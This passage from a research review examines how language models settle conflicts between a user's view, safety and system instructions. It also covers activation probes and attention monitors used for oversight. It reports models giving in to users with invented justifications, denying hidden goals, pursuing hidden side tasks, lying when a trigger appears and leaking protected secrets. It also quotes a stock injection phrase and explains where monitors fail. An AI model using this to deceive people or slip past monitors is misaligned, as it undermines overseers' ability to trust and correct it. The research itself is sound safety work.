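Llama, the model researchers have studied most closely, has three shared heads. This is more than the 0.2 expected by chance, but it is weak evidence for a common circuit.

Chen and colleagues object that Pandey found the heads by comparing prompts that contain wrong opinions with prompts that contain correct ones. Both kinds contain an opinion, so the comparison cancels out whatever the model does with opinions in general, and the heads probably reflect truthfulness. This is a good reason not to treat them as the heads that carry the user's view, but it does not count against the claim that the correct answer is still present, which requires such a truth signal.

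A more serious problem for Pandey's conclusion is that the comparison includes every wrong opinion, whether or not the model accepted it. Gemma-2-2B rejected 72% of them, so its signal for "this is wrong" could come mainly from cases where it disagreed. Qwen3-8B is more informative because it agreed with every wrong opinion in the test set. A probe trained to separate wrong from correct opinions in Qwen3-8B also separated false from true statements, with an AUROC of 0.85 (the chance that the probe scores a random false statement above a random true one, where 0.5 is guessing). Some signal of falsehood therefore seems to persist when the model agrees, although Qwen3-8B's 50% accuracy on statements suggests that it may say yes to almost anything.

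The signal also remains after training that makes models less sycophantic. Meta's update from Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B cut sycophancy from 39% to 3.5%, but the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72. When Pandey trained Mistral-7B to disagree with wrong opinions, sycophancy fell from 28% to 2%, but the AUROC of a probe trained on opinions and tested on statements fell only from 0.844 to 0.836.

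Pandey's findings and those of Joswin and colleagues could both be right, because the two studies tested for different information. Pandey's signal indicates whether the user's claim is correct, whereas the medical probes test for the letter of the correct answer. A model could encode that "hydrogen" is wrong even after the last token's activations no longer encode "helium".

### Whether one truth signal covers sycophancy

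If the model still represents the correct answer in the usual way after giving in, a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements should detect it. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, mainly with Llama-3.3-70B. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes worked well on one another's data but scored an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, answers the model changed to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

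Probes trained on the sycophantic lies scored above 0.95, and a single probe trained on all the kinds of data did well on each. This suggests that the information is re-encoded, since probes can read it, but not along the direction that ordinary truth probes learn. The lies were compared with answers in which the model kept its original choice. If these include cases where the model resisted a user's wrong opinion, the probe could succeed partly by detecting agreement with the user.

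Later training seems to increase the separation. Probes trained on the four kinds of truth other than ethics scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Models can also give in without such training. Kumarappan and Mujoo found that base models flipped at least as often as their instruction-tuned versions in 10 of 12 comparisons across four model families.

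Pandey argues that these results are compatible with the shared heads because full probes pick up details specific to each task, while a simple difference between averages captures what the tasks share. But the paper's appendix describes the probe behind its successful transfers as logistic regression, the same method Ying and colleagues used. A more likely explanation is that the studies measure different things. Pandey reads the last token of the prompt to tell whether the user's claim is false, whereas Ying and colleagues read the model's reply to tell whether the model's own answer is false.

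Genadi and colleagues also found little overlap between their sycophancy direction and known truth directions, and inferred that the mechanisms are related but distinct. Ying and colleagues give a reason to be careful with such comparisons. The usual cosine similarity counts every dimension equally, including those along which activations hardly vary. They weight the dimensions by $\Sigma$, the covariance of the test data:

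$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Two probes can give nearly the same answers even when their ordinary cosine is strongly negative. For example, probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, but if the activations have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 0.01 along the second, the weighted cosine is 0.998. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. A low ordinary cosine is therefore weak evidence that sycophancy and truthfulness are separate. The failed transfers are stronger evidence, because they test the probes' answers directly.

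### How to tell erasure, re-encoding and suppression apart

The most useful test would be to train a new probe to read the correct letter, using only runs in which the model gave in. Researchers could compare it with a probe trained on plain runs and then remove the signal for the user's option. Each of the three possibilities would lead to different results.

| What happened | Probe trained on plain runs | New probe trained on runs where the model gave in | After removing the signal for the user's option |
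|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Ranks the correct letter no higher than the other two | Right about one time in three | The other three options gain equally |
| Re-encoding | Ranks the correct letter no higher than the other two | Reads the correct letter | The correct option gains most only if later layers can use the new form |
| Suppression | Ranks the correct letter second, after the user's | Reads the correct letter | The correct option gains most |

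The new probe's baseline is one in three rather than one in four because the probe can learn that the user's letter is always wrong. Researchers should choose the wrong option at random, since the most tempting wrong answer may give clues to the correct one. They also need to test the probe on new questions, including some that the model cannot answer without a hint. If the probe reads the correct letter on those questions too, it has learned to answer them by itself.

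Chen and colleagues come closest to this test, because they trained probes on the pressured runs themselves. The correct letter was barely readable when the user named an answer, but clearly readable from several heads when the user only expressed doubt. However, they probed only the outputs of selected heads, so the correct letter could have been elsewhere in the last token's vector.

Researchers should also run the test at the answer options, with the opinion placed before the question so that it can affect how the model represents the options. If the correct answer were unreadable there too, the loss would be more extensive than any Joswin and colleagues could have observed, since their hint came last.

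## Models that reason before answering: is the conflict settled across layers or across tokens?

Many current models write out their reasoning, sometimes thousands of words of it, before they answer. The model runs all its layers again for each token, so a choice between helium and hydrogen can extend over thousands of passes. Layer 20 may do different work in the first pass and the five-hundredth, so describing where the model settles a conflict requires naming both a layer and a token.

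A later forward pass can use the results of earlier ones through attention or through the tokens the model has written. An attention head in layer 20 can read the vectors that earlier tokens had on entering layer 20, which contain only what the layers below had computed. It cannot read a result that first appeared in layer 30 unless the model wrote that result as a token. A written token enters the next pass at the bottom of the network, so every layer in that pass can use a choice that late layers made in the previous one.

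### One push against a push at every token

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. It has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. All but the first are mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through six of 128 small networks, called experts, instead of a single MLP. Models like this one often refuse a harmful request in English but comply with it in another language.

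Sarvam-30B detects harm in all six languages tested, although the signal is stronger in English, where probes are about 7 percentage points more accurate. At layer 11, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests is nearly the same in English as in the other languages, with a cosine similarity of 0.90. But the difference between refusing and complying is almost perpendicular to this direction at every layer, and it is largest at the end of the network. An attribution method that includes indirect effects attributed nearly all of the net push to layer 18, where the experts push towards refusal and attention pushes against it almost as strongly. The experts most associated with harm also overlap between English and the other languages at layer 11, but hardly at all at layer 18. The model may therefore detect harm in two languages but refuse in only one, though the stronger English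 signal could also contribute.

To connect detection to refusal, Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at layer 10 in a single pass. This raised the log-probability of a refusal token, read with the logit lens, by 1.70 at layer 10 and 0.62 at layer 14, but lowered it by 1.31 at the output. When they added the direction at layer 10 for every generated token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously accepted and 4% of harmless requests. A random direction of the same strength produced refusals in about 13% of the harmful cases. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model builds up a refusal over many tokens rather than in a single pass.

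The two experiments measured different things. The single-push experiment measured the probability that the next token would be a refusal token, while the repeated-push experiment scored the finished response. Even without the push, the refusal token had a log-probability of about −38 at the output, so the model was almost certainly going to write something else. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that the late layers of a reasoning model favour openings such as "Okay" whether or not the model goes on to refuse. A single push might therefore leave the next token unchanged and still affect the response, because later passes can use the altered vectors. A fairer comparison would score complete responses in both cases.

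Repeating the push at different layers restored refusal in 87% of cases at layer 5, 93% at layer 8, 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. Kompella and Mahajan infer that the model commits around layers 11 and 12, a relative depth of about 0.6. The decline is clear but does not establish a sharp commitment point. The push seems to have had the same size at every layer, while the gap between refusing and complying grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, so a late push was probably weaker relative to the gap. Results also varied between experiments, with a push of the same strength at layer 10 restoring refusal in 65% of cases in the main test and 80% in the sweep.

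More importantly, the sweep locates the decision only by layer. Because the push was present at every token, the sweep cannot show whether the decision could still change after ten tokens of reasoning or after five hundred. The evidence for the claim about generation also comes from this one model. Kompella and Mahajan repeated some of their work on Qwen3-30B-A3B and again found late components pushing for and against refusal, but they ran that model without reasoning.

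### The written reasoning as a separate influence

If the written reasoning carries part of the decision, changing activations while leaving that reasoning alone should have a limited effect. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested this by steering a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning away from refusal. Steering worked least well when the original reasoning stayed in place, better when there was no reasoning, and best when the model wrote new reasoning while being steered. The new reasoning kept about half of its effect after steering stopped.

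So in this model, refusal depends partly on the activations and partly on the text. A study that patches the last token before the answer could find the decisive information there, even though the model had written it hundreds of tokens earlier.

### The refusal cliff

The end of the reasoning can matter too. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal at every token of a model's reasoning about harmful requests. In several poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose and stayed about as high as in well-aligned ones. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, which belong to the fixed sequence that closes the reasoning, and the models tended to comply. The drop was larger in deeper layers. Well-aligned models such as Phi-4-Reasoning showed little or no drop.

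Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, mostly in deeper layers, that suppress refusal. Disabling about 3% of the heads brought the share of harmful responses below 10%. These results fit a version of the attention view in which the decisive selection happens when the model moves from reasoning to answering.

It is less certain that the models were going to refuse up to that point. The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary replies to harmless ones, so it could partly be detecting that a request is harmful, which models represent separately from refusal.

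In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used separate probes for harmfulness and refusal in Qwen3-4B. Harmful and harmless requests were easy to tell apart whether reasoning was on or off. With reasoning off, later layers also separated refusals from compliant replies just before the answer. Within the reasoning itself, the signals for refusing and complying overlapped. This counts against a steady intention to refuse, but Yan and colleagues averaged the scores over many reasoning tokens, which would blur a decision that formed partway through. The attention heads they linked to refusal were mostly in lower layers, while those Yin and colleagues found were in deeper ones. The two groups of heads have opposite effects, so both findings could be right.

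It is unclear whether reasoning makes models less safe overall. In the tests by Yan and colleagues, turning reasoning on raised the rate of harmful responses from 7.6% to 23.1% in Qwen3-32B. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) tested that model and three others, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, with reasoning on and off, and found that the rate of open non-compliance changed by at most 1.5 percentage points.

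### Does reasoning reduce sycophancy or hide it?

In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on about 3,000 questions with correct answers and a similar number about moral dilemmas, social attitudes and the quality of arguments. The prompt named an option the model had not chosen unprompted, presenting it as either the user's guess or a Stanford professor's suggestion. The table shows how often models switched from a correct answer to the wrong one named in the prompt, with and without written reasoning.

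| Model | User's guess, direct answer | User's guess, with reasoning | Professor, direct answer | Professor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

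Reasoning reduced sycophancy in five of the six models, often by more than half, but increased it in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a model still gave in, the reasoning could make the answer look justified. On factual questions, the model most often reasoned towards another option, or none, and then abruptly switched to the suggested one. Less often, it made a calculation error or invented a fact that favoured the suggestion. On opinion questions, it tended to list only the advantages of the suggested view.

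To see when the preference changed, Feng and colleagues divided the reasoning of the three open models (Llama, Qwen and Gemma) into ten equal parts. At each point they used the tuned lens to compare the logit of the model's original choice with that of the suggested option. Before the first word of reasoning, the final layer already favoured the suggestion on average, though just asking the model to reason weakened this preference. During the reasoning, the preference moved gradually towards the original choice in cases that reasoning corrected, and towards the suggestion in cases where the model ended up choosing it.

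Feng and colleagues conclude that the prompt does not fix the outcome. Their averages give only limited support for this, because the researchers grouped cases by the model's eventual answers. If a group contains only cases where the model gives in without reasoning and resists with it, the average will almost inevitably shift from one side to the other. Averaging could also make sudden changes look gradual, as it can across layers. Within each pass, the preference still appeared mainly in middle to late layers, as in the familiar pattern, but it also changed from token to token.

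The written reasoning did not reliably show these shifts. In most of the corrected cases, it neither mentioned the suggestion as something to reject nor discussed the suggested option at unusual length.

### Looking for the sentence that settles the answer

These three open models had not been trained specifically to reason. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, studied four that had, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and measured the effect of individual sentences. The method cuts off the reasoning before and after a sentence, lets the model finish 20 times from each point, and compares how often it reaches the correct answer:

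$$\mathrm{Imp}(s_k) = \mathrm{Acc}(s_{1:k-1}) - \mathrm{Acc}(s_{1:k})$$

Here $s_{1:k}$ is the reasoning up to and including sentence $k$. If 16 of 20 completions that start just before sentence $k$ are correct, and 4 of 20 that start just after it are, the sentence's importance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Duszenko calls a sentence an anchor if this value is at least 0.5.

In the Llama-based model, these sentences were most common 5% to 15% of the way through the reasoning. In one example, the model reasoned correctly about earthquakes and volcanoes until it brought up the user's story of a village destroyed by a tsunami, then switched to the user's answer, tidal waves. This sentence-level analysis is better evidence of timing than the averaged curves because it measures how each sentence changes the final answer.

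However, such a sentence does not always settle the conflict permanently. Duszenko counted 1,462 of them in 509 reasoning traces, nearly three per trace. Accuracy cannot fall by 50 percentage points more than twice unless it recovers in between, so some traces must have turned back towards the correct answer after a sentence that seemed to commit the model to a wrong one.

Probes at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, were only 55% to 68% accurate (chance is 50%). By the end of the anchor sentence, they reached 73% to 78%. Duszenko concludes that the decision is not made in the prompt, but the probes covered only the last quarter of the layers. One of the models is based on Llama-3.1-8B, in which a user's opinion takes effect at the last prompt token in layers 12 to 16, so a probe at layer 28 could miss a tendency that is easier to read in the middle of the network.

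### Choices that are readable before the reasoning starts

In other tasks, the outcome is much easier to predict. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether two reasoning models would call an external tool, such as a search function, or reply without one. Before the first reasoning token, probes predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.90 on both benchmarks. The probes' accuracy dipped early, about 5% of the way through the reasoning, and was almost perfect by the end. The early and final predictions agreed more than 80% of the time.

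This suggests that models often start with a strong tendency, but as with instruction conflicts, the probes may partly be detecting features of the prompt, such as whether any available tool fits the request. Steering along the early direction changed up to 79% of choices, but the researchers kept steering throughout the reasoning. Like the repeated push in Sarvam-30B, this shows that the direction can control the outcome, but it doesn't show that the model had already chosen before it began reasoning.

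*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports that how well probes can predict a model's answer before it reasons depends on whether it needs to reason. In five instruction-tuned models, probes predicted answers about historical anachronisms almost perfectly before the reasoning began, with AUROCs of 0.988 or higher. On logical deduction, where written reasoning improved accuracy more, the AUROCs were 0.69 to 0.88.

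An early preference can predict a model's answer when nothing interferes, but later text can still change it. When Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning about anachronisms with a misleading argument, every model changed more than half of its answers.

Probing a model during its reasoning is also difficult because the text usually names several options before choosing one. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained separate probes to identify the next option the model would mention and its final answer. Just before Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a wrong option, the probes identified that option 96.6% of the time and the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. In Qwen3-8B, on a different task and with a different kind of probe, the final answer was easier to read than the next option. The lens readings of Feng and colleagues could have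 a similar problem, since a higher score for the suggested option may mean that the model is about to name it.

These results don't support a single moment of decision for all tasks. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that in a model that can act or abstain, the decision forms late in the reasoning and not gradually. A model may settle a conflict almost at once when the prompt makes the answer obvious, while a conflict that requires it to work something out can remain open much longer.

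### Where instruction conflicts go wrong in the reasoning

Reasoning text also makes it possible to ask which step of a conflict failed. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, studied cases where a user's request contradicts the system prompt, which should take priority. They sorted failures by the first step that went wrong:

- **Identification:** the reasoning omits or misstates a relevant instruction.
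- **Resolution:** the reasoning contains both instructions but gives priority to the wrong one.
- **Realization:** the reasoning reaches the right decision, but the final response violates it.

The experiments tested Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 541 conflicts over rules such as word counts and 1,860 over safety, such as keeping a code secret. Up to eight unrelated exchanges separated the two instructions. With none, Qwen's failures on the rules were mostly resolution errors, but as the conversation grew longer, identification errors became the main kind. Gemma shifted in the same direction but failed much less often. On safety, Qwen's failures were mostly resolution errors, while Claude's were mostly realization errors. In one realization error, a model noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal a secret code, then included the code in a pseudocode version of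 its instructions.

These steps resemble detection, routing and writing the output, but they describe text, so a failure at one of them does not identify a layer. An instruction missing from the written reasoning may still be present in the activations. In a separate test, Gemma was told to answer only in English and then asked for French. Its compliance with the system prompt fell from 61.7% after one inserted exchange to zero after eight. Yet when asked directly whether the request conflicted with an earlier instruction, it almost always answered correctly, so it could still retrieve the rule when prompted.

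Kariyappa and Suh used this ability for two repairs. In one, a parallel run of the same model checks the incoming message for conflicts and, if it finds one, restarts the reply with a warning. In the other, the model reviews its draft and rewrites it if needed. Reviewing the draft reduced failures on the rules by 81% to 99% in Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. Against attackers who adapted their requests, reviewing the draft reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.3 by 30%, and checking the input reduced them by 45%. Where the reasoning was available, the remaining failures on the rules were more often failures of realization. Reaching the right decision in the reasoning is therefore not always enough, as the refusal cliff also suggests.

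### Restating the three views

For a model that reasons before answering, the late view is ambiguous, because "late" can refer to layers or to tokens. Late layers may choose each next token, but a choice made in the final layer for an early token can shape everything that follows. A stronger claim would be that the conflict stays unresolved until the end of the reasoning. The refusal cliff is some evidence for this claim in poorly aligned models, while the early anchor sentences are evidence against it for sycophancy.

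The attention view must also account for the model's own reasoning. When the answer begins, heads can attend to a conclusion in that reasoning, as well as to the user's opinion or the facts in the prompt. If a head copies "hydrogen" from the reasoning, other heads may have already settled the conflict hundreds of tokens earlier.

If resolution is spread out, contributions to it can accumulate across tokens as well as layers. For refusal, the results from Sarvam-30B and the joint influence of text and activations favour accumulation across both. A small set of heads could still make most of the contribution in every forward pass.

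The commitment point then becomes a boundary on a grid. Let $U$ be the event that the user's side wins. For each layer $\ell$ and token $t$, researchers could measure

$$E(\ell,t) = P(U) - P\big(U \mid \text{opinion erased from layer } \ell \text{ and token } t \text{ onwards}\big)$$

Both probabilities should come from the same reasoning up to token $t$, after which the model generates the rest itself. The erasure would have to cover the stored vectors of earlier tokens that later passes can use. The conflict is settled wherever $E$ has fallen to zero. If it stays unsettled until the end, $E$ should remain high until just before the answer. If attention selects one side early, $E$ would drop abruptly after a particular layer and sentence. If the choice builds up gradually, $E$ would decline slowly across both layers and tokens.

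Repeating the test with the written reasoning held fixed would show how much of the effect depends on the model being able to write different reasoning. With 32 layers, ten points in the reasoning and 20 completions for each combination, the main test would require 6,400 completions per question, so researchers would probably have to start with fewer layers or points.

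## What each pattern implies for monitoring

Developers can monitor a model by running a probe or another detector on its activations while it works. This matters more as visible reasoning becomes less reliable for monitoring, partly because models can do more without it, as Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) point out in *Telling FIBS*.

Such a monitor could detect three things in a conflict. It could detect that the conflict exists, for example that the user's opinion contradicts the model's own answer. It could detect which side is winning, such as hydrogen becoming more likely than helium before the model writes either. It could also detect that the model is acting against what it represents as true, by answering "hydrogen" while its activations still mark helium as correct. A monitor can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. When a model refuses a harmful request, there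 is a conflict but nothing has gone wrong. When a system prompt asks for JSON and the user asks for plain text, one side wins but neither is false.

False alarms matter as much as detection because most replies are harmless. Suppose 1 reply in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 90% of the bad replies but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 replies, it would flag 90 bad and 999 harmless replies, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

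### If late layers settle the conflict

If conflicts are resolved in late layers, a probe near the output can accurately identify which side is winning, but it mostly repeats what the model is about to write. When the answer is a single letter, the developer could read the letter instead. To give an earlier warning, a monitor has to detect the conflict itself in earlier layers, where it cannot yet predict which side will win.

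Google DeepMind's monitor for Gemini works in roughly this way, though its design does not depend on the late view. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the prompt, so they can flag a request before the model replies. Google used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. The table compares the probe the researchers selected with a simple linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the same requests.

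| Error | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed attacks, long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
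| Missed attacks, several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Missed attacks, disguised by another model | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The simple probe scores every token and takes the average, so a short harmful request hardly changes the result in a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens. The selected probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest. The choice of tokens can therefore matter a lot at any layer. The main comparison varied how probes combine tokens and kept the layer fixed, so it does not show that a middle layer is best.

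The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model classifiers, which makes it useful as a first filter. Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the 8% of cases where the probe's scores were least conclusive. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either did alone, although the error bars are wide.

This kind of monitor recognises a type of request, so it raises the same alarm whether the model is about to refuse or help. A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. That may be acceptable for cyberattacks, where a developer wants to know about the request in either case. It would be less useful for sycophancy, because a probe that detects stated opinions would also raise an alarm when the user is right.

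High probe accuracy can also be misleading. Frank found that probes for politically sensitive questions could reach 100% accuracy, but so could probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. On a political topic left out of the training data, the real probes scored 91% to 100%, while the shuffled-label probes scored at chance. A monitor that predicts which side of a conflict will win also needs to be checked against the prompt's surface features, which alone predicted the winner with 0.80 accuracy in instruction conflicts. When the input takes an unusual form, the signal can be weak in the middle layers but still appear in later ones.

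### If attention routes the choice

If attention heads resolve the conflict, a monitor can track where the important heads attend. This could show which instruction or goal the model will follow, before the logit lens shows any preference. Researchers already use this approach to detect prompt injection, in which a document or web page the model reads contains an instruction the user did not give.

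*Attention Tracker* (2024) relies on what it calls the distraction effect: when a prompt contains an injected instruction, certain heads move their attention away from the original one. To find these heads, the researchers compared ordinary sentences with versions that ended in "Ignore previous instruction and say ...". They kept the heads whose attention reliably separated the two groups, taking into account how much it varied within each. The detector then computes

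$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{(\ell,h) \in H} A^{(\ell,h)}(I)$$

where $H$ is the set of selected heads and $A^{(\ell,h)}(I)$ is the share of attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the original instruction $I$. If the heads give the instruction 60% of their attention on average, the score is 0.4. If an injection reduces this to 20%, the score rises to 0.8.

*Attention Tracker* reports that a head that shows the effect on one dataset also shows it on others. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) applied the procedure to newer models, using 30 ordinary sentences and 30 injections to select 19 heads in a Qwen model and 12 in a Gemma model. A few simple examples are therefore enough to choose the heads, though attackers may write injections that look nothing like those examples.

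A similar monitor might detect persuasion by recording which option a decision head such as L17H24 attends to. It would miss part of the effect, because persuasion also changes what these heads copy. It could also miss other kinds of pressure. For example, when a user only expresses doubt, some of the heads involved are different.

A shift in attention is not evidence of a problem, because L17H24 also helps the model use new information that it needs for a correct answer. In prompt injection, the developer can specify in advance which text contains instructions and which is only data. *Heads of Security* (2026), which also links injection to shifts in attention, limits its method to settings with such a boundary. But a user's mistaken opinion usually comes in the same message as the question, so no such boundary shows which text the heads should attend to.

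Reading attention also has practical drawbacks. The fastest software for running models does not return attention weights, so *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* had to use a different implementation. Its Qwen model has full attention only in every fourth layer, so the method has no heads to read in the other layers. The paper also tests a probe on the residual stream at the last prompt token, which avoids both problems. Such a probe could detect changes in what the heads copy as well as where they attend, but the developer has to choose a layer for it.

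### If the choice is spread across depth

If components at many depths contribute to the outcome, a monitor should read several layers. Anthropic's probe reads all of them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, joined the vectors from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 and trained a linear probe on the result:

$$p_t = \sigma\big(w^\top [\,r_t^{(1)};\, r_t^{(2)};\, \dots;\, r_t^{(L)}\,] + b\big)$$

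Here $p_t$ is the estimated probability at token $t$ that the exchange is harmful, $w$ and $b$ are the values the probe learns, and $\sigma$ converts a score into a number between 0 and 1. The monitor averages scores over neighbouring tokens so one odd token does not set off an alarm.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set the threshold so that the probe would block 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe that read every layer, and probes that read fewer layers did worse.

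For the final system, Anthropic paired the probe with a separate classifier model. During a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. In about 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious vulnerability, but no single method got detailed answers to all eight test questions. Reading every layer adds little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that an all-layer probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running even a 4-billion-parameter model as a separate monitor needs 8 billion.

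The result fits the spread-out view, which predicts that probing more layers helps, but it has other possible explanations. Different kinds of harm may become detectable at different depths, even if one layer determines how the model responds. The probe also reads the reply as the model writes it, so it partly detects that the model has already started to comply.

Other comparisons show less benefit from additional layers. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) compared an ordinary linear probe at a relative depth of 0.8 with a probe that used the vectors from all layers to describe each input by its angular distance from a fixed set of reference examples. The single-layer probe was slightly better at recognising unsafe replies, with AUROCs of 0.965 and 0.886 on two datasets, against 0.949 and 0.875. The all-layer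 probe was better at predicting whether a model would solve a mathematics problem, at 0.818 against 0.779. Because the two probes also represented the activations differently, the comparison does not isolate the effect of using more layers. Developers can also move the all-layer probe to another model without having to find the corresponding layer.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) combined probes from different depths and found that they generalised no better than the best single probe. Combining them could still reduce false alarms. If two probes each catch 90% of attacks, wrongly flag 10% of harmless prompts, and make independent errors, requiring both to flag a prompt lowers false alarms to 1% but detection to 81%. Requiring only one to flag it raises detection to 99% but false alarms to 19%. In practice, two probes on the same model are unlikely to make independent errors.

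In Mistral, requiring the shallow and deeper probes to agree lowered false alarms by 12 to 25 percentage points without letting more attacks succeed. In Llama, the deeper probe, at layer 15, flagged everything, so requiring agreement gave the same result as the shallow probe alone. In the same paper, accuracy on the training data was a poor guide to which layer would work on new inputs. Reading several depths therefore makes most sense when a developer doesn't know which layer will remain reliable, or when attackers are trying to evade the monitor.

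### When the model acts against what it represents as true

Deception probes are meant to show that a model knows its answer is wrong, which none of the monitors described so far can do. In 2025, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that a linear probe on a single layer caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that the released code set the alarm threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole replies. Correcting this reduced the detection rate to 73.2%.

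Cooney and colleagues then tested whether such probes work on models that learned to lie through training. They trained 13 models with hidden behaviours and used the models' written reasoning to check that they held the relevant beliefs. One model assumed that every user was female and chose feminine endings when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender. The table gives median results for Apollo's method and for a new probe applied to the model's answer to "did you lie in the last message?". Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on lies and on honest replies, so 0.5 is chance.

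| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's method | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

An AUROC of 0.75 means that both probes still tended to score trained lies above honest replies. Part of the failure therefore comes from the threshold, which the researchers set using ordinary conversations. A monitor can fail in a new setting because its threshold is wrong there, even if its scores are still informative.

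Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results with 163,016 training transcripts and probes that read six layers between relative depths of 0.3 and 0.9. After a reply, they added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". They tested eight models that denied having a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight and 0.63 for the worst. But the model's own probabilities for "Yes" and "No" worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 versus 0.908 for the most flexible probe.

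The probes had a clearer advantage with agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. Some agents had a hidden task in addition to the user's. On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the hidden task began than a monitor using the language model Kimi K3 did. Even that false-alarm rate could be too high for long tasks, because if errors were independent, about 40% of honest 50-step runs would set off at least one alarm.

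How much the six layers contributed is unclear, because Hollinsworth and colleagues also used more training data and new probe designs. With Kimi K3 as the agent, probes that combined information across layers and tokens reached 0.98, while an average of separate linear probes reached 0.89. That average also covered several layers but used only one token, so the difference does not isolate the effect of using several layers.

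Another of their tests examines behavior close to sycophancy. They chose questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then used a hint about an answer key to make it switch. In all but the smallest models, the most flexible probe separated changed answers from unchanged ones almost perfectly. However, the probe read the model's reply when asked whether it would have given the same answer without the answer key. The probe may therefore have detected the hint's influence, so the result does not show that the original answer was still present in the activations.

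A monitor also has to distinguish a model that lies from one that is wrong. *Rift* (2026) compared two such models. One knew the truth but lied when a trigger was present, and the other had learned only the wrong answers. They gave identical wrong outputs, but the paper reports an internal signature that separates them.

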